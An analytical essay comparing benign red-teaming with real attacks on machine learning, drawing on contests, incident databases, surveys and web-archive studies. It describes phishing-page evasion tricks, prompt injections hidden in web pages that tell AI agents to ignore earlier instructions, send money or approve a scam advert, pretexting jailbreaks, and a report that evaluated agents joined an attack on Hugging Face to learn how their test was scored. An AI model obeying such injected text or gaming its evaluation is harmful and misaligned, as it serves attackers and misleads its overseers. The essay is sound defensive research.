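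A 2021 contest shows how much rewards can influence an attack. The organisers gave contestants ten phishing pages and seven machine-learning detectors. Contestants had to alter the pages' code so that the detectors no longer recognised them as phishing, without changing how the pages looked on screen. They could send unlimited queries, but the ranking also favoured those who used fewer. Within 42 days, four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

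Measured by the number of queries, the first team's attack took the least effort and the fourth team's took about 31 times as much. Apruzzese and colleagues reached a different conclusion after obtaining the submission records from the organisers. One person made the 608-query attack and finished on day 12. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, finished on the last day and made sophisticated changes that drew on extensive knowledge of how web pages work. The team with 9,982 queries seems to have automated its attack, which probably took little human effort.

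The query count doesn't include the winners' time and expertise, which a criminal would have had to pay for. Nobody knows how long the winners worked, since their first recorded submission came on day 31. They said they had first thought of building a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw how few queries the leader had used. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt some of this account because the dates don't fit well. A phisher who wasn't competing on a leaderboard might have built the copy anyway, or tried to hire the person who finished in 12 days.

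### Time, law and knowledge of the trade

Many people who attack language models aren't paid to do it. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 attackers in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Some worked on professional red teams, but most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what the models might do. They set themselves games, such as getting a chatbot to suggest crimes or explain how to raise the dead, and shared the results online.

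Most of the non-professionals who spoke to Inie and colleagues estimated that they spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack. They stopped when the output was good enough, which for a social-media post might mean one funny answer. A fraudster who wants a chatbot to write to victims every day for a month would need a more dependable attack. This difference could also matter in professional red-teaming, because even the professionals said they collected techniques from Twitter.

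The interviews provide little evidence about criminals. Inie and colleagues recruited people who discussed their attacks openly, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. Their finding that the activity is "non-malicious" is partly a result of whom they interviewed, but it does describe the people whose jailbreaks were easiest for developers to find.

Some attacks take longer than any red-team exercise. A fraudster can open a bank account, pay rent from it for a year and only then use it to steal. A red team with a month can't do this, so the bank won't learn how its fraud-detection model treats a thief with a long, ordinary account history. This limitation applies only to slow attacks. Testers may have the advantage with attacks that can be carried out quickly, because a salaried team can spend three weeks on something that a thief would abandon after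 a day.

Legal and ethical limits rule out other attacks. The bank's red team agreed not to threaten staff or touch customers' money, but a gang could bribe one of the analysts who review held transfers. No tester can try that on a real analyst without permission, and getting permission would make the test much less informative. The bank could ask its staff what they would do, but their answers would reveal little because they would probably all say they would refuse.

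Even testers with technical expertise may also lack knowledge of the criminal trade, such as what a stolen account costs or which kinds of customer take weeks to notice a missing payment. The leading teams in the phishing contest knew a great deal about web pages, but the contest didn't require them to know which pages people fall for. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 37.8% of respondents relied on a specialist in the subject their system dealt with. If a company needs a specialist to build a system, an attacker may need similar knowledge to exploit it.

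### Testing the model and guessing at the harm

Researchers often have access to a model but not to the system around it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer defence against spam. The first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike an ordinary user's. Only the fourth examines what a post contains, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack. A spammer generally can't tell which layer blocked them.

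A researcher with a copy of the content model might find a picture that it wrongly accepts, but that picture would be useless to a spammer whose account Facebook has already closed. A spammer with a good supply of old, genuine accounts might succeed with pictures that the researcher would consider too crude to try.

Some academic attacks do consider the whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues praise one in which researchers made real self-driving cars stop by showing them flat "phantom" figures. The researchers had guessed that the developers would give priority to human shapes, and the cars responded as the developers had intended. The team's benign purpose did not keep it from thinking about the whole system. It also had access to real cars, which most researchers don't have.

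A tester also can't easily know whether a harm would really happen. If a chatbot agrees to write a letter for an investment scam, the tester can judge whether the letter looks persuasive, but can't send it to real people to see how many would lose money. Even judging the output is difficult, and *STAR* (2024) cites earlier work in which people often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Sinha and colleagues report a related criticism, that jailbreak research fails to consider whether the forbidden content was available through an ordinary web search. A tester may therefore count an attack as a success when its output would be useless to a criminal. A tester may also dismiss a dull answer that contains the one detail a criminal was missing.

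Testers may also assume that opponents think as they do, which makes all this worse because they may not notice what they have left out. The Defense Science Board saw this habit in military red teams, and AI red teams may be prone to it because their members are often alike. *STAR* reports that in earlier studies most red-teamers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, that men often outnumbered women, and that most red-teaming used English. A team that writes all its attacks in English could miss a weakness that is obvious to a fraud ring working in Portuguese. But this has little to do with motive, since a company could fix much of it by hiring equally well-meaning testers who speak Portuguese.

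None of these differences shows that malicious attackers are more skilled than benign testers. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts in real conversations were no more complex than ordinary chat, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. It suggests that novel and complex jailbreaks may come only from academic research. Many of the users in these conversations were probably hobbyists rather than criminals, but the finding is still a reason to expect that benign testers try some attacks that malicious attackers never would, and miss some that they do use. Step 2 is therefore more convincing as a claim that benign and malicious attacks differ than as a claim that benign tests are too easy.

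### Pranksters, bounty hunters and impostors

Some attackers are hard to classify as benign or malicious. Inie and colleagues interviewed someone who had been shown a website that generated illustrated stories for children. He told the people who showed it to him how to attack it, and when they tried, the site began displaying pictures of beheadings. They made no money and may have meant no harm, but a child who opened the site that day could still have seen the pictures. Pranksters probably choose attacks more like hobbyists than like thieves, because they want a shocking result that others can see, whereas a thief would usually prefer to go unnoticed.

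Bounty hunters are benign for the same reason as salaried testers, but they earn money for whatever works, so they have less reason than academics to prefer novel attacks. Researchers have begun to treat bounty hunters and academics as separate sources of attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks from the AI company Anthropic's bounty programme, from expert red-teamers at the British and American government AI safety institutes, and from academic papers. Most came from experienced red-teamers attacking safeguards in actual use, whereas earlier work relied mainly on academic attacks. The collection is therefore probably closer to what a determined criminal would try, but a difference remains because the company decides which flaws earn a bounty and hunters have little reason to look for others.

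A criminal could join the same programme, report two minor flaws to look respectable, and keep a third to sell. The company's exercise would then have included a malicious attacker without revealing the attack that mattered. Step 1 therefore needs a small change: an exercise reveals only the attacks that its testers both try and report.

AI agents can be even harder to classify as benign or malicious. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was evaluating joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how their test was scored, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published that August by METR, an outside evaluator.

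### Does motive matter, or only skill?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that motive is irrelevant, because a model gives the same output for an input whoever typed it. On this view, testers who miss an attack weren't skilled enough, and the remedy is to find better ones.

A malware contest in 2020 supports the objection. Contestants first submitted detectors, and then others tried to get 50 malicious programs past them without breaking the programs. The winning detector stopped 77% of the malware submitted in the attack round, and it had a layer meant for attackers who probed it with repeated queries. The winning attackers got all 50 programs past every detector by hiding the malware inside other programs, which they described as a known and simple technique. These benign testers chose the kind of technique that a criminal might well have chosen.

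The phishing contest is evidence that incentives affect which attacks people choose from those they have the skill to carry out. By their own account, the Kaspersky scientists changed their whole approach because of the ranking, although they were no more or less skilled than before. The reward for saving queries led them to a slow, careful attack, and a reward for saving time might have led them to a quick one.

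The sceptic is right that malice adds nothing by itself. A tester with a thief's knowledge, budget, deadline and prospects of payment would probably try much the same things as the thief. Companies can provide some of these conditions. The bank could pay its red team according to how much money it moves, or hire someone who has spent ten years investigating fraud, but it can't let the team bribe an analyst or empty a customer's savings account. So step 2 is a reasonable description of how most benign testers have worked, but it need not always hold, and the gap should shrink as their conditions become more like a criminal's. Someone would have to compare testers' attacks with a good collection of real ones to find out how much of the gap remains.

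## How little is recorded about real attacks on machine learning

Two public databases are the obvious places to look for real attacks. The AI Incident Database gathers news reports about harm involving AI, and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Searching for researchers' terms is a poor way to find crimes, though, because a journalist writing about someone who fooled a face scanner will probably call it fraud.

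### The two databases in 2026

By the end of July 2026, the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1618. The 2022 figure counted reports, and one incident can have many, so comparing the two makes it look as if the database hasn't grown. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new incidents from May to July, up from 109 in the previous three months.

Very few of the entries describe attacks on a model. Among the first 122 titles in the May-to-July batch, about three seem to do so. Someone reportedly hid a prompt injection in a petition to a Brazilian labour court to manipulate an AI system there. Others took over well-known Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support bot, and a user of X got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. In most of the other entries, people used AI against other people, as in the batch's 27 scams and impersonations, or AI failed without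 an attacker, as when a robotaxi drove into a flood.

Atherton warns against treating the batch as a measure of how often incidents happen. After seeing reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo, he searched back through the local press and added a cluster of older cases. If he had spent that time on payment fraud, the batch would look different. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but this is little evidence about attacks on models. The OECD has a larger collection, with about 19,565 incidents and hazards from news articles, but it also includes cases that aren't attacks, such as a lawsuit over the use of a product database to train ChatGPT.

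MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is devoted to attacks, and it labels each case as either an incident or an exercise. In the exercises, researchers or security companies showed that an attack was possible. Exercises make up 12 of the first 17 cases and a similar share (8) of another 13 that MITRE added between December 2025 and March 2026, or 20 of 30 in total. EC-Council, which sells security training, counts 57 case studies in ATLAS and describes them all as "real-world".

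The ten incidents also differ in kind. In one, researchers found that anybody could register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company. Four others involved real attackers who didn't have to fool a model. For example, one group planted a malicious package among the software that users of PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit, install automatically. Another used OpenAI's service as a hidden channel for sending commands to malware.

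That leaves five cases in which someone apparently tried to make a model misbehave, and two clearly worked. In 2016, internet users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse, and two people in China later defeated a tax office's facial recognition and collected $77 million. A prompt injection inside malware had no effect on the models researchers tested, and an attempt to make Amazon's coding assistant delete users' files failed because of a syntax error. In the fifth case, an unidentified person or group flooded a virus-sharing site with altered copies of one family of ransomware, perhaps to mislead detectors that learn from such samples.

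Thirty cases are only part of the catalogue. The rest include at least one more plain crime, in which a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims using forged identity documents and photographs of himself in wigs. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies, monthly updates and a faster way to analyse new incidents. Sixteen organisations contributed, five of them banks, so MITRE may hear about attacks that newspapers never report. Still, none of the ten incidents was an attack on a bank's own model.

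### Eight attacks and six reasons for doubt

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), examined eight supposedly real attacks, mostly from ATLAS. They counted an attack as real if it happened outside academia, against the owner's wishes and with malicious intent. They gave six reasons for doubting that a case was real or that it called for a robust model, one that attackers can't easily fool.

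| Reason for doubt | Cases |
|---|---|
| The attacker had an easier way to the same goal | Hat that defeats face recognition |
| The attack wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wants | Hat; copying a translation model; spam filter; voice verification |
| Measures outside machine learning would largely prevent it | Tax-office fraud; voice verification |
| Academics ran it on prepared data, without a full system | Hat; copying a translation model; voice verification |
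| Academics ran it realistically but without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to | Copying a translation model |
| Outsiders told the owner about the flaw, and criminal use remained unconfirmed | Malware detector; spam filter; leak of facial-recognition data |

The hat carries a printed pattern that stops a camera from recognising the wearer, but anyone nearby can see that the wearer is hiding something. The copied translation model handled one pair of languages. A commercial service covers over 100 languages, or roughly 5,000 pairs, and a thief who wanted them all might as well build a new system. The eighth case, which raised none of the six doubts, began in 2011 when Google produced evidence that Microsoft's search engine was copying its results, but this was a dispute between companies and neither side needed machine learning.

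The tax-office fraud is the only case in which a criminal made money by fooling a model. The objection to it also differs from most of the others. Raff and colleagues point out that fingerprints or in-person registration would have been safer than face recognition. That is a good argument about how to design a tax office, but it gives no reason to doubt that the attack happened.

The review excluded cases that people carried out entirely by hand, such as Tay, and then reported no poisoning attack by someone without inside knowledge of the model, although Tay was more or less such an attack. The review is therefore good evidence that the attacks researchers study are rare among well-known crimes, but weaker evidence that criminals do not attack machine learning.

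### When a robust model is worth having

A robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so whether a company should want one depends on how often people attack its model. Raff and colleagues work this out with a simple calculation, in which *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, and that all mistakes are equally harmful.

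The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p*, and the robust model's is 1 − *A* + *z*. The two are equal when *z* = *pA*. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the break-even loss of accuracy is 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model is worth having if its accuracy is at least 94.05%.

Suppose the best available robust model is 93% accurate. It is worth using only if attacks make up more than 2/95 of inputs, or about 2.1%. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. Robust training raises the threshold again because it can take from 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

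A company can't use the databases to work out whether its own *p* is 0.2% or 2.1%. Raff and colleagues use their own judgement instead, rating *p* as "low" or "medium" for some kinds of attack and close to zero for others. On this basis they advise most companies against robust models, but make exceptions for governments, financial institutions and companies that supply models to others. The advice may well be right, but it depends on *p*, which nobody has measured.

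They also suggest that a company could measure *p* by picking predictions at random and checking them thoroughly. If 1,000 checks turn up no attacks, *p* is probably below 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of finding none would be only about 5%. This works only if the people checking can recognise an attack.

### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover attacks that never made the news, but the early ones mostly asked about worries and precautions. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations. Poisoning worried them most, but only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. In 2021 Boenisch and colleagues found that practitioners had little awareness of machine learning security. Later papers give the number of people surveyed as either 72 or 83. In 2022 Bieringer and colleagues conducted 15 interviews and found signs of rudimentary attacks.

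In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) came closest to counting real attacks. In an anonymous survey, they asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever experienced someone getting around their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning. Of the others, nine gave too little detail to classify, six described data breaches and four described ordinary security problems, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

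Even the five reports are shaky evidence. Two were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. One was a vague remark about retraining systems to give false outputs. In another, users sent spam to improve their job searches. The most detailed answer came from someone whose company had hired a partner firm to label its training data. The partner's employees feared that automation would replace them, so they stalled or sabotaged the work. This was data poisoning by insiders, which a red team would probably not have thought of.

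The count may also be too low. One respondent mentioned only in answer to a later question that users had been testing which comments set off the spam filter and sharing what they learned. Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online communities, so the 3.6% is a poor estimate for industry as a whole.

We know almost nothing from surveys about attacks after 2022, when companies were connecting language models to their email and payment systems. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023. Five had come across vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects, but perhaps nobody ever tried to exploit them.

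According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the consultancy Gartner predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. These surveys contain no evidence that the prediction came true, though none of them could have ruled it out.

### Rare, unnoticed or unreported

The record could be thin because attacks are rare, because victims don't notice them, or because those who notice keep quiet.

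Apruzzese and colleagues found many evasive phishing pages when they went through one security company's logs, so attacks of this kind do not seem to be rare. Poisoning and model theft may be rare, but finding out would take a similarly thorough search in places where attackers could profit from them.

If victims tend not to notice attacks, most known attacks should be obvious ones, and the subtle ones should be discovered late. The cases in ATLAS fit this fairly well. The attack on Tay was plain to see, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. The tax fraud began in 2018 and lasted long enough to bring in $77 million.

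If victims keep quiet about attacks, anonymous surveys should turn up some that the databases lack, and the number of reported attacks should jump when a law requires companies to report them. The sabotaged labels are the kind of incident a company would disclose in an anonymous survey but not to a newspaper. MITRE names the target's owner as the source of the report in only three of the ten ATLAS incidents, and all three involved public products, where silence would have been difficult.

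All three explanations can be true at once, and their effects multiply. In an invented example, attackers target machine-learning systems 1,000 times in a year. Victims notice 10% of the attacks, or 100. They recognise 20% of those, or 20, as attacks on the model and blame the rest on bad data or ordinary fraud. They report 10% of the 20, so the public record has two entries.

There would also be two entries if only two attacks had happened and the victims had reported both. A law requiring companies to report every attack they recognised would raise the total to 20, but the 980 unrecognised attacks would still be missing.

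A longer record could still misrepresent how common each kind of attack is, because victims notice some kinds more often than others. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 attacks are public pranks and 900 are quiet frauds, and that victims notice 55 of the pranks and 45 of the frauds. Pranks are then 10% of all the attacks but 55% of the noticed ones. Researchers who weighted their tests by that record would prepare the defence mainly for pranks. Step 3 of the argument is about how few real attacks are on record, but the bias in which ones get recorded is at least as serious.

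But step 3 is true mainly of the public record. Large email providers and antivirus companies deal with malicious attackers every day. Berlin of Sophos has said that many commonplace attacks already get past detection, and his company presumably has copies of many of them. Such companies have experience with spam, phishing and malware, though outsiders rarely see it. There is much less sign that anyone has a large collection of real poisoning attacks, model thefts or attacks on AI agents.

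### Proving how an attacker did it

An input that evades a detector may not reveal how it was made. Suppose a phishing page with a blurred bank logo gets past a detector that looks for logos. The phisher may have blurred the logo by hand because that worked last year. Or a program may have tried thousands of small changes on a copy of the detector, using gradients to choose each one, and produced something that looks like a blur. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove which method was used, and say that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker.

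Other evidence sometimes helps. Thousands of nearly identical queries in the detector's logs would point to an automated search, but an attacker who practises on a copy, as Microsoft's red team did, leaves no such queries in the logs. A large batch of samples can also reveal the method. The altered ransomware samples on the virus-sharing site all had the same compile time, and the researchers eventually worked out which code-rewriting program had been used, but not who had used it or why.

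It can even be hard to tell whether there was an attacker. One practitioner told Grosse and colleagues about an apparent case of poisoning, in which a new version of a malware detector performed worse than the old one. The cause was a badly configured filter that had let one very common family of malware dominate the training data.

The databases contain no proven case of a criminal using gradients, partly because such a case would be hard to prove. Apruzzese and colleagues still think that the phishers they studied probably used simple methods, since these take little effort and work well. The method often doesn't matter when judging a test. If criminals' pages have blurred logos and the testers' pages don't, the testers have missed something, however the criminals made the blur.

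## What observed attackers do

Incident databases include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Researchers can also search company logs and public web pages for unreported attacks. Several groups have done this, and their results allow a rough comparison between what malicious attackers do and what testers usually try.

### A hundred phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues asked a security company whether its analysts ever came across adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model get them wrong. The company's phishing detector uses several image models to check screenshots of web pages for features such as a known logo or a login form, then scores how likely each page is to be phishing. It sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

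The researchers limited their search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. That month the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100. By then they had checked about 4,600 pages, so roughly 2% qualified. The others had confused the detector for more ordinary reasons, such as a company's new logo or the changing backgrounds typical of Netflix.

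| What the phisher did | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped an image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Overlaid or repeated forms and images | 10 |
| Put a pattern in the background | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
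| Masked part of an image | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one trick.

None of these tricks requires knowledge of the model. Many stop software from reading the company's name, and phishers have used similar ones for decades. In the phishing contest, the altered pages had to look the same on screen, and research on images often limits attackers to changes that people can't see. Real phishers don't follow this rule, because plenty of people will type a password into a page with a blurry logo. A tester who kept every change invisible would miss most of the attacks in the table. Some of the difference between the contest and the real attacks comes from the detectors, though, since contestants could only alter a page's code and this detector looks at pictures.

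Some of the 100 pages may not be attacks on the model. A page might lack a logo because its creator was trying to fool a detector, or because they were lazy. Phishers can't see this detector's scores, so to learn anything about it they would have to buy the company's product, open their own page and wait to see whether it ended up on a blocklist.

The sample also included only pages that left the detector uncertain, so the researchers never saw a page that fooled it completely. Suppose phishers put up 1,000 crudely altered pages and another 100 carefully optimised against a copy of the model. The detector is uncertain about 10% of the crude pages but only 1% of the optimised ones, because it confidently classifies the rest of those as legitimate. The sample then contains 100 crude pages and one optimised page, so optimised pages make up about 9% of the attacks but only 1% of the sample. The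 researchers might also fail to recognise that one page, since a screenshot with tiny changes to its pixels can look the same as an unaltered one.

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't rule out gradient-based attacks even among the 100 phishing pages they studied. Their thesis that real attackers don't compute gradients rests largely on the effort such attacks take. Simple tricks had some success against a commercial detector, so most phishers had little reason to try anything harder. The argument is weaker for a phisher who needs to get past the detector every time.

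### Why spammers learn little from being blocked

Facebook's four-layer defence against spam suggests another reason why attacks are crude. The model that examines a post's content is only the last layer, so a spammer whose post disappears can't tell whether the picture, the account or the speed of posting caused its removal.

Apruzzese and colleagues also report that the layers share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may face a lower limit on its activity. A separate component then selects a response, which may be banning the user, removing the post, showing a puzzle meant to stop bots, or taking no action yet. The same post can get different responses at different times, for reasons the spammer can't control.

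An automated search for a weakness in the content model requires feedback on whether each small change to the picture helped. The spammer often can't get that feedback, and Facebook's check for automation is designed to detect the rapid queries such a search requires. The spammer is therefore being fairly sensible in changing several things at once and seeing which posts survive.

Even a perfect attack on the content model might achieve little. If each of the four layers independently stops half of the spam that reaches it, one spam post in 16 gets through. A spammer who always beats the content model gets one in eight through, but so does one who always beats the account checks, perhaps with stolen accounts. A spammer who cares about profit will choose whichever is cheaper.

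This explains why crude attacks would make sense, but it isn't evidence of what spammers did. The researchers, one of whom worked for Facebook's parent company, Meta, describe the company's defence but don't count the attacks on it. The explanation also doesn't cover attackers who can download the model they want to fool, or a very similar one.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

More recently, attackers have begun targeting AI assistants that read web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. Their search covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They then checked the matches, because many came from tutorials and news articles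 about prompt injection. Of 31,206 matches, including some from two search engines for internet-connected machines, they confirmed 15,387 as prompt injections.

Prompt injections of this kind are rare and repetitive. The archive contained them on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million, and on only 285 hosts, and 54 templates account for 95% of the instances. Many are also old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the affected pages, and about two-thirds of those from a year before already had an injection.

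About 70% of the instances were in places that browsers don't display, such as comments in a page's code or the headers a server sends with the page. This placement may not be malicious, since a header is also a natural place for a site's owner to leave a message meant only for machines.

The table gives the main purposes that Khodayari and colleagues identified. One instance can have several purposes, so the numbers add up to more than the total number of instances.

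| Apparent purpose | Instances |
|---|---|
| Fill the AI system's output with junk | 8,469 |
| Restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source, business or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Make a system run harmful commands | 157 |
| Extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues class the junk as offensive, but much of it probably comes from site owners who don't want AI programs copying their pages. About four-fifths of the instances in the archive came from the site's own operator. The most common template is a request for random numbers, which would be of little use to a thief. A site owner who spoils a company's data does intend some harm, so the distinction isn't clear-cut, but defending against such an owner doesn't test how well an assistant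 would resist fraud.

Counting only promotion, harmful commands and the extraction of secrets leaves at most 1,691 instances, or 11% of the total. Even these include 48 attempts by or for job candidates to impress screening software. Fewer than one instance in a thousand was an attempt to extract secrets. Some of the unclear cases may also be malicious.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They gave 13 models pages containing 100 different injections, each in four formats, and asked for a summary each time. Models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 0.6% for commercial models with private weights, and 8% for small models when the page arrived as plain text. Removing a page's code makes it easier to read but also removes the signs that some of the text was hidden. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection and still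 followed it.

The 8% is not a success rate for malicious attacks, because the researchers drew their 100 examples from the whole collection, which includes copyright notices and jokes. The models' only task was also to write a summary, so the result doesn't measure how often an attack would get an assistant with access to someone's email to forward a message or pay a bill.

### Pranks, experiments and a scam

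In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a similar search of Common Crawl. Google first looked for familiar phrases, then had its Gemini model judge the intent of each suspicious text, and then had people review the results. Most of what it found wasn't malicious in any strong sense. Pranksters told AI assistants to change their tone, businesses told them to recommend the business, and some site owners told them to leave the site. One site contained text meant to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.

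Google used the word "malicious" only for attempts to steal data or destroy files, and found few attempts at theft. Even most of the malicious attempts seemed to come from individual site owners running experiments or pranks. Researchers had published more advanced methods of stealing data in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them. This is fairly good evidence that research was ahead of practice, at least on public websites. Attackers might use the better methods in emails or shared documents, which a web archive doesn't contain.

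The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so this could be a rise from 25 cases to 33. Google takes the rise as a sign of growing interest in such attacks, though it could partly reflect people copying jokes from one another.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more alarming account in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), which describes 12 cases from the company's own monitoring. One page is designed to make an AI agent send $5,000 to an online payment account, another is designed to make it buy running shoes, and a third promotes a site that imitates a well-known betting company. The hidden text on the shoe page says that a test will fail if the agent doesn't act at once. This may be a pretext to hurry the agent, or the page may really have been a test.

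Unit 42 ranks these cases by how much harm they would do if they worked. A page that tells a visiting AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if the page's owner only wants to annoy scrapers. Google saw similar commands and thought them unlikely to succeed. Unit 42's ranking is useful for deciding what an agent should never be able to do, but it is a poor guide to how many serious criminals are attempting these attacks. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that block these attacks, and that is a reason to read "critical" with some care.

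The clearest crime is a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contains 24 attempts to convince an AI ad reviewer that the page has already passed its checks. The scammers made some of the text invisible, put some of it into code and repeated the message in several languages. They also labelled the methods in the page's code. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad checker in actual use.

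Most of the scammers' techniques would be familiar to a researcher, but Unit 42 had seen no earlier report of anyone attacking an AI advertisement checker this way. The scammers put all 24 methods on one page instead of looking for the best one, which takes little extra effort and succeeds if any one method works. A tester who measured each method separately might report 24 low success rates and miss their combined effect. If each worked independently 3% of the time, at least one would work with probability 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The real figure is probably lower because the attempts aren't independent.

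In Unit 42's wider collection, 85.2% of the methods for getting past safeguards were what it calls social engineering, which resembles the way fraudsters deceive people. Examples include claiming special authority and presenting a command as a security update.

### Pretexts, patience and stolen models

Criminals who use chatbots usually want to harm someone other than the company that runs the chatbot. But if the model's safeguards block them, they need a jailbreak, which the company may see in its logs. In November 2025, Google reported that attackers posed as students to get past the safeguards, and in its shorter summary it also mentioned people posing as researchers.

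The May 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a series from Google's threat-intelligence group, describes a hacking group that told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and made up a story about examining a device for flaws. Telling such a lie takes no special knowledge of the model. Real auditors ask similar questions every day, and the model has no easy way to check who is asking.

Benign testers tell models the same sort of lie, but the two groups differ more in what they do next. APT45, a hacking group linked to North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. Presumably most of that effort went into the hacking rather than the jailbreak. A tester who stops after getting one forbidden answer won't find out whether the safeguards would interrupt an attacker who sends thousands of related requests.

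Google also describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones that uses Gemini to operate the phone. The program gives the model a harmless role and a description of the screen, prompts it to work out where the buttons are, and then taps the location the model returns. Calculating a button's position is not a forbidden task, so a red team that only checks whether the model refuses dangerous questions could pass the model without testing this kind of misuse.

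Attackers can also get round limits on their accounts. Google found some who registered accounts automatically and moved from one free trial to the next. Others can buy access from a criminal middleman. In February 2026, Google reported that an underground service called Xanthorox claimed to have its own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. One skilled jailbreaker can therefore supply many unskilled customers, so the customers' skill is a poor guide to the quality of the attacks a defence must withstand.

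That month Google (2026) also reported that it had not seen direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and often state-backed hacking groups. "Direct attacks" must mean something narrower than lying to a chatbot, since Google had already caught such groups doing that. However, Google said it had stopped frequent attempts at model theft by private-sector organisations around the world. This is an important addition because model theft is nearly absent from the public incident databases. The kind of attacker is also unexpected, and a red team that imagines only criminals and spies would overlook a rival company with a large budget.

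These reports miss some attackers, as the phishing study did. Google notices people who claim to be students but don't act like them. An attacker who poses as a security auditor and asks only what an auditor would ask may never give Google a reason to look more closely. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves nothing in Google's logs.

### Attackers who study the defence

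Some security researchers think the thesis about gradients underestimates the best attackers. In *Adversaries sometimes compute gradients* (2024), the pseudonymous researcher 5stars217 argues that state-backed groups have machine-learning teams and help from universities, and that they strongly want to stay hidden. Such groups don't like to leave things to chance, so they study defensive products or steal them.

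An attacker doesn't need the exact model to do this. Models trained on similar data often make similar mistakes, a property called transferability, so an attacker can practise on a public detector and then try what worked on a private one. 5stars217 trained a phishing detector on public data and examined which features of a page made it look less suspicious. Adding code intended to help visually impaired users lowered the detector's confidence that a page was phishing. A phisher could learn this without sending any queries to the target company.

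5stars217 also responds to the point that a model is only one layer of a defence, arguing that serious attackers already disguise their software from the other layers, so they may as well deal with the model too. This is persuasive when dealing with the model takes little extra work, but less so for Facebook's system, where the attacker may not know whether the model was the obstacle.

The reply's evidence is weak. 5stars217 asserts that threat intelligence supports the claim about state-backed groups, but the worked examples come from researchers. In one, a researcher copied a security product's model and used the copy to get past the product. This proves that the method works, but not that a malicious attacker has used it. In the clearest example involving real criminals, they broke into systems that companies use for machine learning, where they could have stolen or poisoned the models,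 but they mostly ignored the models and used the computers to mine cryptocurrency.

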